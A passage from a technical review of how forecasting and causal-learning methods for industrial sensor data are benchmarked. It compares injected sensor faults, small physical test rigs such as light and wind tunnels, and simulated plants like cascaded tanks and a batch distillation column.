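The result also depends on what the model has to forecast. When Windmann and colleagues had the models forecast only the oil temperature from ETTh1, Chronos-2 moved from the highest degradation to the second lowest, so it would be premature to call it fragile in general. For all seven forecasters, the worst fault over the 96-hour horizon also changed from an availability fault to a value fault.

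In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) independently found a similar weakness in pretrained models. They tested 21 models on six datasets with four types of fault at five levels of difficulty, and placed each fault where it would hurt most, for example near a change of trend or at a peak in a cycle. The foundation models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile under faults. In SensorFault-Bench, by contrast, Chronos-2 never had the lowest error on clean data.

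Zhao and colleagues also found that more accurate models were generally less robust, as the 2025 study had suggested. One model had the second-lowest clean error and the highest error under faults. The ranking by clean error changed little when a fault affected only the readings, but it no longer held when the fault was meant to change the underlying process. Every catastrophic failure occurred in tests of the second kind. This fits the small differences in SensorFault-Bench, where all the faults are in the readings.

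### No remedy worked everywhere

Windmann and colleagues also tested seven methods for making forecasters more robust:

- **Adversarial training** searches for the small change to the input that raises the error most, and trains the network on it.
- **Randomized training** adds random noise to the training data.
- **Fault augmentation** adds artificial sensor faults to the training data.
- **Ensembles** combine the forecasts of several models.
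- **Randomized smoothing** combines a model's forecasts for several noisy copies of the same window.
- **Adaptive robust loss** changes how strongly large misses influence the training.
- **RevIN** rescales every window by its own mean and standard deviation, and reverses this in the forecast.

A network that trained on the test faults would have an unfair advantage, so the benchmark uses seven other fault types for training. For example, the training drift grows over time while the test drift is constant, and training faults amplify a signal while the test fault weakens it. However, one training fault imitates lost data packets by repeating the last value, which closely resembles the stuck sensors and missing data in the test.

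The table shows the average change in worst-scenario degradation compared with the same networks without the method. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Beijing Air Tiantan | Penmanshiel WT08 | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Randomized training | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
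| Ensembles | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Randomized smoothing | +0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.021 |
| Adaptive robust loss | −0.024 | +0.144 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| RevIN | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

Whether adversarial and randomized training help depends on which kind of fault does the most damage. On the Beijing and turbine data, that is usually noise or another value fault, and both methods help because they train a network to handle slightly wrong values. The worst faults on the traffic data are missing data and stuck sensors, and training on slightly wrong values helps little when a reading stops changing.

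Fault augmentation appears to help on all four datasets, but on the Beijing and turbine data it made results worse in one of the three training runs. On ETTh1 it helped in every run, but never by more than 0.003. It also helped in every run on Traffic, by 0.009 to 0.043, though this gain may be partly due to the similarity between lost packets and missing data.

RevIN raised the degradation on every dataset in every run, although it lowered the clean error on ETTh1 and Traffic. Its arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a faulty sensor reads 0.75 too high throughout the window. RevIN subtracts the window's mean, so the network gets the same input and makes the same forecast as it would without the fault. RevIN then adds the mean back, including the extra 0.75, which makes the whole forecast for that sensor 0.75 too high. This step helps a forecaster follow real changes in level, but RevIN applies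 it even when the change comes from a sensor fault.

These results support no general recommendation for engineers, except perhaps to use ensembles, which lowered the average clean error on all four datasets in all three runs. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) starts from the measured weakness and looks for an architectural change that restores the lost accuracy.

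### Standard severities and single faults

Windmann and colleagues state that their scores cannot certify a forecaster as safe. They chose the strongest settings so that results would be comparable across datasets, and they did not estimate how often or how severely sensors fail in the field.

The same standardised severity can also correspond to very different physical errors. If the level in a tank has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and a controller holds a reactor's temperature to a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the strongest drift in SensorFault-Bench would be 15 centimetres for the level and 0.15 °C for the temperature. An operator would worry about the level drift but might never notice the temperature drift. Users can replace the standard settings with values from their own fault records, but their results are then not comparable with the published ones.

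The benchmark also adds faults one at a time, whereas real faults can share a cause. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which a low battery disturbed every temperature sensor at once. The benchmark can freeze all channels together, but it limits drift, noise and the other value faults to half the channels. It doesn't combine different faults, such as a drifting sensor during a communication failure.

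Even the undisturbed recordings contain gaps. In the Beijing data, 1.34% of the values that the models had to forecast were missing from the source, and Windmann and colleagues filled them with the last available reading. A model that forecasts a flat line there gets credit for matching the filled-in values.

They recommend using the benchmark to screen forecasters and then testing the remaining candidates on recorded faults from the system in question. The second step remains difficult because few operators have such records.

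### Why the benchmark leaves out plant simulators

SensorFault-Bench accepts only faults that a tester can inject into any recording and score against the values recorded afterwards. Windmann and colleagues also require that the faults share a single severity scale, take little computation, and need no simulator of the particular system. These rules exclude process changes, faults that spread between components, and controller reactions.

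To score a forecast after a pipe has clogged, a tester has to know how the plant would have behaved with the clog, but the recording shows only how it behaved without one. According to Windmann and colleagues, the behavior with the clog would have to come from a digital twin (a detailed computer model of one particular plant) or another accurate simulator. They left simulators out because a benchmark that runs on any dataset can't depend on them, not because they consider simulated plants misleading.

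Controllers are the most serious omission because they act on sensor readings. A level sensor stuck at a high value can make a controller drain the tank, but in the recording the sensor worked and the tank stayed full. A tester who alters the reading but scores forecasts against the original recording would mark a forecast of an empty tank as wrong, even though the tank would have emptied. Adding faults to recorded data is sound for sensors not used for control, such as most of those at an air-quality station, but for a sensor inside a control loop it is sound only until the controller reacts.

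The same objection applies to the most dramatic results of Zhao and colleagues. In one of their fault types, a drifting sensor changes the true state of the equipment downstream, but they still score every forecast against the original recording, in which this change never happened. They do this to measure how well a model recovers the true future from corrupted input. If the equipment had really changed, however, the recorded future would no longer be the true one, and a model that correctly predicted the effects of the change would score worse for it.

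### What falsified readings cannot test

Adding faults to recorded data can't show how a plant would respond to a new setting. Suppose a three-tank plant never had both connecting valves open at once during the recording. A tester can change the recorded valve positions to "open", but the recorded levels will still be those of a plant with at least one valve closed. Calculating the right levels takes equations for the flow, which means simulating the plant. The generalisation scenarios of the three-tank study therefore have no counterpart in either fault benchmark.

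A small example in Schmidt, Plambeck and Fey's *Assessing Robustness in Data-Driven Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems* shows how easily a tester can misread a model's response to a changed input. They simulated a thermostat and trained a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, to predict the next temperature. When they slightly altered the target temperature, the prediction changed most near the point where the boiler switches on or off.

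That may be a weakness of the model, but it may also be correct. In Schmidt and colleagues' system, the temperature rises by 10 degrees per unit of time when the boiler is on and falls by 2 when it is off. If a slightly higher target switches the boiler on, the true temperature one unit of time later is 12 degrees higher than it would otherwise have been, and a model whose prediction stayed the same would be wrong. Schmidt and colleagues therefore advise checking such findings against the system itself. They could easily do this by running the simulation again with the new target, but someone who had only a recording would have to go back to the plant.

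Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, object more broadly that corrupting the readings shows how a model performs on corrupted readings, but not which patterns it gets wrong when every reading is correct. They draw a comparison with carmakers, who test components on rigs, one influence at a time, before testing the whole vehicle under more realistic conditions. In their view, developers of foundation models have skipped the first stage.

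Jander and colleagues therefore generated artificial series and changed one property at a time while keeping the random noise identical. One series rises and falls steadily, changing direction after a fixed number of steps, like the level in a tank that fills and empties on a timetable. They varied this number from 5 to 100 and found that both Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5 failed abruptly at some values. No sensor was faulty in these tests, so injected faults would not have exposed the problem. A recording of a real tank would have revealed it only if the tank happened to run on a timetable that the models could not handle.

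## The case for small physical test rigs

An experimenter who wants to know what happens when two valves open at once can also build the tanks, open the valves and measure the water. Nobody has to write equations for the flow, and the readings contain the sensors' real noise. But a rig small enough to build and understand may have little in common with a chemical plant.

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) make the fullest case for this approach in *The Causal Chambers*. They argue that researchers often can't judge whether a simulator's assumptions hold in the real world, or what happens to an algorithm when those assumptions fail. With data from complex real systems, nobody knows the right answer in enough detail to score a method against it. They therefore built two devices based on textbook physics and had a computer run the experiments.

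| | Light tunnel | Wind tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Coloured light source, two rotating polarizers, light sensors, camera | Two fans, hatch, four barometers, speaker, microphone |
| Numerical and categorical variables | 41 | 32 |
| Variables the experimenter can set | 32 | 21 |
| Examples of settings | Brightness of each colour, polarizer angles, exposure time | Fan power, hatch position, barometer precision |
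| Examples of measurements | Light intensity at three positions, electric current | Air pressure, fan speed, sound level |
| Fastest sampling | 10 per second | 7 per second |

A polarizer is a filter that passes light vibrating in one direction. When light goes through two of them, the intensity I behind the second depends on the difference between their angles, θ₁ and θ₂. For real polarizers, which always leak a little, Malus' law takes the form

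I = β₀ + β₁ · cos²(θ₁ − θ₂)

The term β₀ is the leaked light. Turning one polarizer 60 degrees from the aligned position cuts the rest of the light to a quarter, and turning it 90 degrees removes the rest completely. With the lamp at full brightness, this formula explains 99% of the variation in measured intensity.

The wind tunnel is closer to an industrial plant. Fans push air through it, much as pumps push water, and the hatch acts like a leak of adjustable size.

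### Knowing what causes what

For each chamber, Gamella and colleagues drew a graph that serves as the answer key. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes later measurements of the second. They derived the arrows from the physics and the design of the device, then checked them with randomized experiments. A missing arrow is less certain, because an effect may be too weak to detect. The graph also has no variable for the weather, which shifts all the barometer readings at once.

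Some effects come from the hardware rather than the laws of airflow. The two fans share a power supply, so raising the power of one slightly changes the current that the other draws. When the computer switches a fan off, its speed sensor keeps reporting the last measured speed while the fan slows to a stop. A simulation of the tunnel based only on fluid dynamics would probably omit both effects.

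### Where real data exposed a weakness

Gamella and colleagues found the clearest gap between synthetic and real data in symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. They gave a pretrained model 1,000 measurements from the light tunnel and ran it five times from different random starting points. The formulas differed greatly between runs, although all fitted the data about equally well. On synthetic data that followed Malus' law with added Gaussian noise, the same model found the correct formula every time, so a test on synthetic data alone would have missed the problem.

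Gamella and colleagues also ran PCMCI+, a method that infers causes from time series, on 10,000 wind-tunnel observations. It missed most of the known effects and did about as well as random guessing. They count this as another mismatch between synthetic and real performance, but the evidence is weaker because they describe no matching synthetic run. They also used a statistical test that looks for linear relationships, while the pressure from a fan grows roughly with the square of its speed. PCMCI+ might have done just as badly on data from a simulator with the same curve.

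Two methods applied to the light tunnel found the strong, linear effects of the lamp's colours but did poorly on the effects of the polarizers and some weak additional lights. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to the methods' assumptions, so here too a suitable simulation could have revealed the problem.

Another task tested sensitivity to small changes in the input. A neural network had to infer the position of the hatch, in effect the size of a leak, from the pressure curve that follows a short burst of the intake fan. It was trained on 4,000 curves from a barometer that averaged four raw readings per measurement, and it failed when the barometer averaged eight instead. If the errors of the raw readings are independent, this change reduces the noise by about 30%, which an engineer would consider an improvement. The three-tank benchmark tests only increases in noise.

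In a simpler task, linear models predicted the reading of one light sensor. Models that used other sensors as inputs were more accurate under the training conditions, but did worse when the experimenters changed something that affected those sensors. The most stable model used only the lamp settings, which are the direct causes of the reading. Later studies have reused the tunnel for this kind of test. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) applies weak and strong changes to it, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) adapts the light-sensor task.

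### Recovering causes from images

Causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden causes behind raw data such as images. In a plant, this could mean working out from unlabelled camera footage which pumps are running and how far each valve is open. Researchers have mostly tested such methods on synthetic data they generated to fit their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of them on the light tunnel.

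The hidden causes were the tunnel's five settings: the brightness of red, green and blue, and the two polarizer angles. The experimenters chose these settings, so they knew the right answer. They also chose them to fit each method's assumptions about how the causes influence one another, so physics determined only how the settings produced the images and readings.

They then repeated the experiments with a simulator that received the same settings. It calculated the sensor readings from equations and the images with a small neural network trained on 108,900 real pictures. The simulator had no noise, so the same settings always produced the same output.

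| Method | What it receives | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | 60,000 images from six conditions, five of them with one cause shifted | Correlation with true causes 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Multiview CRL | Images and sensor readings that share some of their causes | Recovers colours but not angles | About the same |
| CITRIS | A sequence of images and a record of which cause the experimenters changed at each step | R² of 0.092 | 0.120 |

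A perfect score would be 1 for both the correlation and R², the share of variation that a model explains.

Contrastive CRL did well on the simulated images and failed on the real ones. It also infers a graph of how the causes affect one another, and the average number of errors in that graph rose from 2.0 to 7.6. On the real images, the graph changed considerably between training runs. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise. That is plausible, since the method has to detect small shifts in the hidden causes, but the simulator also smooths out fine reflections from the polarizer frames, which may explain part of the drop. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would show how much of the drop comes from noise alone.

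Multiview CRL is a method for finding what two groups of readings have in common. It recovered the three colours shared by the images and the first two light sensors. The images and an angle sensor share only one polarizer angle, which it failed to recover even though the sensor reading is almost a direct copy of the angle. The failure was in the part of the network that processed the images. When Gamella and colleagues trained that same part with labels, it predicted the angles almost perfectly (R² = 0.993), so it could represent them but had not learned to do so without labels.

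CITRIS failed on both kinds of data despite a training sequence of 80,000 steps. Gamella and colleagues could not find the reason. They suggest that one of CITRIS's many interacting parts may have failed and made the others perform worse.

A separate network trained on 5,000 labelled images explained 98% of the variation in the five settings on one dataset and 91% on the other, so the images contained the necessary information.

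Of the three failures, only Contrastive CRL's depended on the data being real. The other two methods would also have failed in the simulator, so a researcher could have discovered their weaknesses without building anything. Their developers had validated them on other data, and an independent test exposed the weaknesses.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, prefer to make simulations more realistic. They see a dilemma between realism and precise evaluation, and respond with about 200,000 simulated images and 3 million video frames whose causes are known exactly. But images that look realistic to a person can still lack the details that make a method fail. The light tunnel's simulated images look much like its real ones, yet Contrastive CRL scored three times as high on the simulated ones.

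### Whether only failure is informative

Gamella and colleagues write that in their test "only a negative result is truly informative", because a method that fails on such a simple system can be expected to fail on more complex ones, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

Suppose that 20 of 100 methods would work in a real plant. If 19 of these 20 pass a test on a rig, and so do 40 of the other 80, the results are:

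- Of the 41 methods that fail on the rig, only 1 would work in the plant, or 2%.
- Of the 59 that pass, 19 would work in the plant, or 32%.

Failure nearly rules a method out, and success raises its chances of working in the plant from 20% to 32%. The rule is roughly right in this example, although success is also some evidence. Suppose instead that the rig poses a difficulty of its own, and only 10 of the 20 good methods pass. Then 20% of the methods that pass would work in the plant, and so would 20% of those that fail, so neither result is evidence about whether a method would work there.

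The rule therefore holds only if the rig is easier than the plant in every respect that matters, and the light tunnel may not be. By Malus' law, the image's brightness depends only on the difference between the two polarizer angles, so a method has to infer the individual angles from a faint ring of reflected light at the edge. In a plant, a camera might show a valve handle's position clearly, so a method that failed to infer the angles could still read the valve.

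A method may also fail because of how researchers trained it. To guard against this, Gamella and colleagues first ran each method on synthetic data like that in its original paper, consulted developers, and tried many training settings, none of which helped much. They still concede that the network design or too little data could explain the failures of Multiview CRL and CITRIS, but argue that they tested the methods as a practitioner would find them. Failure in such a test gives an engineer good reason not to install the published version of a method, but gives researchers less reason to abandon the idea behind it.

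Later results support the warning about success. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong performance on the light tunnel for a network trained only on synthetic data to infer causal graphs. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then compared that network with 17 other methods on a large collection of simulated systems. Its average F1 score for identifying causal links and their direction was between 0.41 and 0.43, compared with 0.52 to 0.63 for the best method on the same data.

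Success may not even carry over to a second test on the same rig. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) uses 52 cases from the light tunnel to test methods of fault diagnosis. When the true cause was among the measured variables, a method called RCG scored 100% and the paper's own method, RCA-DCM, scored 88%. When the researchers hid the true cause, RCG's score fell by 50 points, while RCA-DCM's barely changed, at 87%. The second test is probably more relevant to a plant, where many possible causes have no sensor.

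### Forecasting the effect of a new setting

The chambers are especially useful for checking what-if forecasts. Some pretrained forecasters accept a planned control setting as input, such as a fan's power over the next few minutes. An operator can compare forecasts for two plans and interpret the difference as the effect of the change. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested whether this interpretation is justified.

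In the wind tunnel, the computer had varied the fans at random, so Bai could estimate the intake fan's true effect on air pressure from the pooled data. The effect was 16.4 pascals over the full range of fan power. The pretrained models predicted only 0.2 to 0.5 times this effect. If an operator raised the power by a fifth of its range, the pressure would rise by about 3.3 pascals, but the forecasts would show a rise of 0.7 to 1.6 pascals. In the light tunnel, the models predicted 0.6 to 0.8 times the true effect of the red light on a sensor.

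In Bai's synthetic tests, the models had made the opposite error, exaggerating the effect of the control setting when a third variable influenced both the setting and the outcome. For a true effect of 1, Chronos-2's estimate was on average 0.77 higher than when the setting varied at random. Bai writes that these tests could not have revealed the models' weak responses on the chambers. A different simulation might have, since work by Won, which Bai cites, found weak responses on simulated engineering systems.

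Bai then trained Chronos-2 further on 3,000 synthetic series in which the control varied independently of the third variable. The model's response rose to 0.65 to 0.73 times the true effect in the wind tunnel, but overshot to 1.6 to 2.1 times in the light tunnel. With only one chamber, Bai could have mistaken the remaining error for a constant that a simple correction would remove.

On the ETTh1 transformer data, a simple regression gave a negative effect of one load variable on oil temperature, while Chronos-2 gave a positive one. Nobody had varied the load at random, so Bai could not tell from the recorded data which was right, and concluded that the data could not be used to validate the forecasts as estimates of the load's effect.

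### Learning control on real hardware

A rig also lets researchers train a controller on the process itself. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes a low-cost tabletop water channel in which a reinforcement-learning agent learned to control the chaotic flow behind an obstacle within minutes, without a simulator. *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025) describes a similar experiment in a wind tunnel, where an agent moves flaps at the back of a model vehicle to reduce drag. One controller remained effective at all the wind speeds tested, which is a modest test of generalisation.

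Experiments on small test rigs can be quick because air and water respond fast at this scale. *Deep reinforcement learning for separation control in turbulent wind-tunnel flow* (2026) reports a short training time, although its controller improved the flow only in part of the tunnel. A distillation column can take hours to settle after a change, so training an agent on one would take far longer.

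### Costs and limits

The chambers collect data quickly for real equipment. At 10 measurements per second, the light tunnel produces 864,000 a day without supervision. It would take about two hours to match the number of time points in the 630 hours of recordings from the Straubing distillation plant, though the number of measurements is a poor guide to how many different situations they cover.

A simulator is still far faster. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) used a newer version of the light tunnel to generate 5,500 samples for each experiment and repeated this 20 times. At the original tunnel's top speed, that would take three hours per experiment, whereas a computer could calculate as many readings from the optical equations in seconds. Gamella and colleagues left out a step in the CITRIS procedure partly because it required another dataset from the tunnel.

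One solution is to use the simulator for the search and the rig for the final test. *CIDER-FM* (2026) compares seven combinations of observational and experimental data on the light tunnel's simulator to find which is most useful to a model, and fixes that choice before testing it on real measurements. This saves time on the rig but could miss a combination that works well only on real data.

The chambers have 32 and 41 variables, against 52 in the usual Tennessee Eastman dataset, so the number of variables is a smaller limitation than it seems. However, many of the chambers' variables are settings that affect a single sensor, light crosses the tunnel almost instantly, and neither chamber has a recycle loop like that of the Tennessee Eastman process. Larger rigs such as the SWaT water-treatment plant are more like industrial plants, but listing every cause and effect in them would be much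 harder.

The chambers also lack the layers of controllers, alarms and safety shutdowns that surround an industrial process. The wind tunnel does have one control loop, in which the computer adjusts the fans to keep the pressure constant. An experimenter could program a false barometer reading into this loop, let the fans respond and record the true pressure with a second barometer. This would capture the physical response to a false reading, which falsified recordings cannot do, but none of the case studies by Gamella and colleagues includes such a test.

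Faults in the chambers are harmless by design. Opening the hatch imitates a leak, and lowering a reference voltage far enough makes an angle sensor return the same reading at every angle. These are real physical effects, and the experimenter can repeat them as often as necessary. But the chambers do not reproduce foaming liquids, clogged pipes or overheating reactions, so a detector that finds every fault in the wind tunnel is still untested on the faults plant operators fear most.

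## What a simulated plant leaves out

A simulated plant includes only the effects that its developers wrote into its equations, but many of the omissions are harmless. An omission matters when adding the missing effect would make an acceptable learned model unacceptable or change which model ranks first.

### Omissions in the tank equations

The three-tank equations describe how gravity moves water between tanks, and little else. A real apparatus would differ in at least five ways:

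- Its tanks would have a rim. In the equations, a level can rise without limit.
- Its valves would take time to open, and the water in the pipes would take time to speed up. In the equations, both happen instantly.
- Its sensors would lag behind the water and might be badly calibrated. The simulated sensors have random errors but no delay.
- Its parts would wear. Deposits would slowly narrow a valve, whereas a simulated valve coefficient of 0.1 stays at 0.1.
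- It would probably have controllers that react to the readings. The simulated plant follows a fixed timetable.

Whether these differences matter depends partly on the time scale. A valve that takes one second to open would hardly affect the forecasts with one-minute time steps. Overflow is harder to dismiss, and researchers have measured it well.

### Overflow in two real tanks

The *cascaded tanks* benchmark, which Maarten Schoukens and Jean-Philippe Noël presented in 2017, consists of recordings from two water tanks. A pump lifts water from a reservoir into the upper tank. The water runs through a small hole into the lower tank and through another hole back into the reservoir. The recordings include the pump voltage and the water level in the lower tank, but not the level in the upper one. Researchers fit a model to one recording, which has 1,024 readings taken four seconds apart, and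 test it on a second of the same length. In the test, the model receives the pump voltage and has to reproduce the lower tank's level over the whole recording without using measurements of it along the way.

*Nonlinear System Identification: A User-Oriented Roadmap* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) explains that the square-root law of the three-tank equations also describes these tanks as long as neither is full. The law no longer holds when a tank overflows. In units where the flow through the upper hole equals the square root of the level, the hole lets out 2 units of water at a level of 4, so the level stays constant if the pump supplies 2. If the pump supplies 4 instead, the law predicts that the level will rise to 16, where the outflow is also 4.

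If the real upper tank is only 10 high, its level stops at 10 instead of reaching the simulated 16. About 3.2 units flow out through the hole and the other 0.8 spills over the rim. Some of the spilled water falls into the lower tank and some into the reservoir, in partly random proportions, so the lower tank receives between 3.2 and 4 units. The simulation also remains wrong after the overflow stops. When the pump slows down, the real upper tank starts to drain from 10 and the simulated one from 16, so the simulated tank feeds the lower one for too long.

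Several groups have published their models' errors on this benchmark. Wigren, Wågberg and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, fitted physical equations with and without a term for overflow. Champneys, Beintema and colleagues (2024), in *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks*, tested ten standard models and collected the best results from other work. Forgione and Piga (2020), in *Continuous-time system identification with neural networks*, used one small network for each tank. Piga and Forgione (2026), in *ASIA*, let an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 try 15 designs by itself. The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) on the test recording, in volts because the level sensor outputs a voltage.

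| Model | Test error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root flows only | 0.64 | Wigren and colleagues |
| Linear model | 0.59 | Champneys and colleagues |
| LSTM | 0.49 | Champneys and colleagues |
| GRU | 0.40 | Champneys and colleagues |
| One small network for each tank | 0.33 | Forgione and Piga |
| Network chosen by the AI agent | 0.30 | Piga and Forgione |
| Square-root flows, friction losses and overflow | 0.28 | Wigren and colleagues |
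| Physical model combined with a learned one | 0.19 | Champneys and colleagues |

Small differences in this table mean little, so the first two rows are best read as a tie. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models* (2025) warns that researchers have divided the data differently, and published errors for a linear model range from 0.59 to at least 0.75.

In a simulated plant that obeyed the square-root law, the model in the first row would be almost perfect, and no network could beat it. On the real tanks, it only ties with a linear model, and an ordinary GRU clearly beats it. Adding terms for friction and overflow puts the physical model ahead of the GRU. A benchmark without overflow would therefore have misled an engineer who had only the textbook equations and was deciding whether to use them or train a network.

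The equations leave out more than overflow. According to *How consistent is my model with the data?* (2017), Holmes and colleagues objected that the usual tank model assumes laminar (smooth) flow, which they considered improbable. Schoukens and Ljung add that the level sensors are uncalibrated, which may distort the readings further. *Identifying Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the benchmark does not describe how the pump or the sensors respond, so a model has to learn that from the recordings too.

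### A simulated copy of a distillation plant

The closest measurement of the gap between a simulated and a real chemical process comes from the German research unit that recorded 119 experiments on its batch distillation plant. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* replays those experiments on a simulator of the same plant, which members of the unit built with colleagues at a Fraunhofer institute.

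Most of the simulator's parameters come from the plant itself, such as the weight of the glass and steel that the process has to heat. A few correction factors were adjusted until the simulation matched one ordinary experiment, then kept fixed. In four experiments the liquid separated into two layers, which the simulator can't represent. These four are therefore not among the 115 experiments with measured and simulated records in the published dataset.

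The study calls the replays predictions because nobody tuned the simulator to the later experiments. However, the researchers used each experiment's measurements to set the pressure drop along the column and the share of condensed liquid flowing back into it. Anyone simulating an experiment before it was run would have to estimate both.

With this help, the simulator followed the main trends well, even in an experiment with only about a third of the heating power used for calibration. The curves diverged in a few places:

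- Late in the calibration run, the temperature at the top of the column rose too early, and the flows of product and returning liquid changed too early as well. The researchers blame their simplified treatment of heat losses and of the liquid held in the column.
- When the heating power changed, the temperature in the heated vessel was noticeably off.
- After a pressure disturbance, the simulated plant did not recover as the real one did. The simulator has no pressure controller, and for numerical reasons it could change the pressure only more slowly than the plant did. The largest errors were in the flows.

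A detector that recognises a pressure fault by what happens after it could therefore learn the wrong pattern from the simulation. One that raises the alarm when the heating power changes would be much less affected, because the simulator reproduces the direction and rough size of that change.

The gap is larger for faults, as the simulator covers only 36 of the 71 anomalies with a confirmed cause. Most of the 36 are changes to settings such as the pressure, heating or returning flow. The simulator already takes these settings as inputs, so the researchers only had to enter each new value and its start and end times. They could simulate leaks and the removal of liquid in a similar way.

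Simulating foaming would need new equations for how liquid and vapour move through the column. Adding an error to a simulated temperature curve can reproduce sensor noise and drift, but not their effects on the plant when the sensor belongs to a control loop. About half of the plant's conventional sensors do, according to the sensor list in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*. A false reading from one of them changes the heating or a flow, and a simulator without the controllers can't calculate that change.

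In experiments with such anomalies, the simulation covers only the undisturbed periods. Anyone who pairs recordings with simulations has to check the configuration files, which state whether the simulator includes each anomaly, to avoid comparing a recording of a foaming column with a simulation of one running normally.

### Which models the omissions favour

A simulated plant can leave out physics, such as overflow; faults, such as a drifting sensor; and variety in operation, if it always runs the same steps at the same settings. Foaming is an example of both missing physics and a missing fault, because the simulator can't produce the fault until the physics is added.

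Most omissions from a simulated plant improve some models' scores more than others, so they can change the ranking. One exception is independent noise in the readings that a model has to forecast. This noise adds the same amount to every model's expected MSE, so leaving it out makes the scores too good but doesn't change the ranking.

When a simulator leaves out physics, it favours models that share its assumptions. The square-root model of the cascaded tanks is the clearest example. Scenario 7 of the three-tank benchmark also favours models that treat the valves as independent, so success there is weak evidence that a model would work on a plant where the valves affect each other.

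Evidence from another industry supports this. *When is gray-box modeling advantageous for virtual flow metering?* (2021) compared physical, learned and mixed models for estimating flow rates. The mixed models beat the physical ones when the process departed from the equations, and beat the learned ones when training data were short. But known flaws in the equations did not reliably predict which model would do best in a given case, so the researchers conclude that some trial and error is unavoidable.

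Missing physics can also change how purely learned models rank against each other. Champneys and colleagues compared a GRU with a Gaussian process, which predicts by interpolating between similar training examples. On an electronic circuit that imitates an oscillating spring, the Gaussian process had one fifth of the GRU's error (0.30 against 1.49 millivolts). On the tanks, the GRU had the lower error (0.40 against 0.62 volts), and the Gaussian process did slightly worse than a linear model. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, including the amount of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overflow, but it is a reason not to assume that a ranking will stay the same when the equations change.

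Some models can't represent the missing effect. *Non-intrusive nonlinear reduced-order modeling with variable projection* (2026) fitted a model to the tanks that allows only quadratic and bilinear terms (squares of variables and products of two variables). It concludes that these terms may not be enough for this system and that networks seem better suited. On a simulated plant with mild nonlinearity and no rim, the same model might look like a good choice because it is fast and easy to interpret.

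When a simulator leaves out some faults, the score for each fault it includes can still be correct, but the average is not a fair summary of what the detector can do. Suppose that two detectors face the 71 anomalies of the distillation plant, of which the simulator covers 36. Detector A finds 32 of those 36 and 7 of the other 35, while detector B finds 28 and 24. A finds more of the simulated faults (89% to 78%), but B finds more of all 71 (73% to 55%). The simulator's average would favour A because A is good at spotting changed settings, which are the easiest faults to simulate.

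When the test set lacks the same variety as the training data, a model can score well by memorising. The networks in the three-tank study memorised the fixed cycle, and nothing in the standard scenario penalised them for it.

A network can have a low error on its training recording and a much higher one under conditions that the recording lacks. Forgione and Piga's network had an error of 0.08 volts on the training recording and 0.33 volts on the test recording. The error was largest near the end of the test, when the level fell to about 2 volts, which never happened in the training recording. Recordings from real plants have such gaps too, but in a simulation another run is enough to fill them.

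Models also differ in how much their accuracy drops under operating conditions unlike those in their training data. Schoukens and Ljung describe an experiment on the fuel supply of a diesel engine, in which engineers used two kinds of input signal to train a Gaussian process and a model that joins many linear models together. Both worked well on signals like those in their training data. On the other signals, the joined linear models sometimes made large errors, while the Gaussian process made only small ones. Testing only on signals like the training data would not have revealed this difference.

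### Putting the omissions back

Developers can add missing effects to a simulation one at a time. HAI-CPS, for example, already includes fluctuating pumps and clogging filters. Adding overflow to the three-tank plant would require a limit on each tank's level and a rule for where the spilled water goes. A researcher could then test the same networks with and without overflow and see whether their ranking changes. Researchers can't run this comparison on a recording, because they can't remove overflow from it.

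However, modelling one effect at a time may not be enough. Wigren and colleagues fitted four versions of the cascaded-tanks equations, all of which stop the levels at the rim. The versions differ in whether they include extra terms for friction losses and whether water spilled from the upper tank can reach the lower one. The table shows their test errors in volts.

| | Without spilled water | With spilled water |
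|---|---|---|
| Without losses | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| With losses | 0.90 | 0.28 |

Adding the friction losses alone made the model worse, although it fitted the training recording better. Adding the spilled water alone helped somewhat, and adding both cut the error by more than half. A developer who had tried only the friction losses would have concluded that they were not worth modelling.

The reason may be that the extra terms do more than describe friction. In the best version, the fitted loss term speeds up the flow out of the upper tank and slows the flow out of the lower one, which is odd if both represent the same effect. Schoukens and Ljung report that in earlier work on the same tanks, the loss terms improved the model far more than friction could explain because they also compensated for other flaws. So a simulator can match a plant well for partly the wrong reasons, and it may then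 predict poorly under conditions that weren't used to fit it.

Testing every combination of effects quickly becomes impractical as well, so developers need some way to decide which omissions deserve attention.

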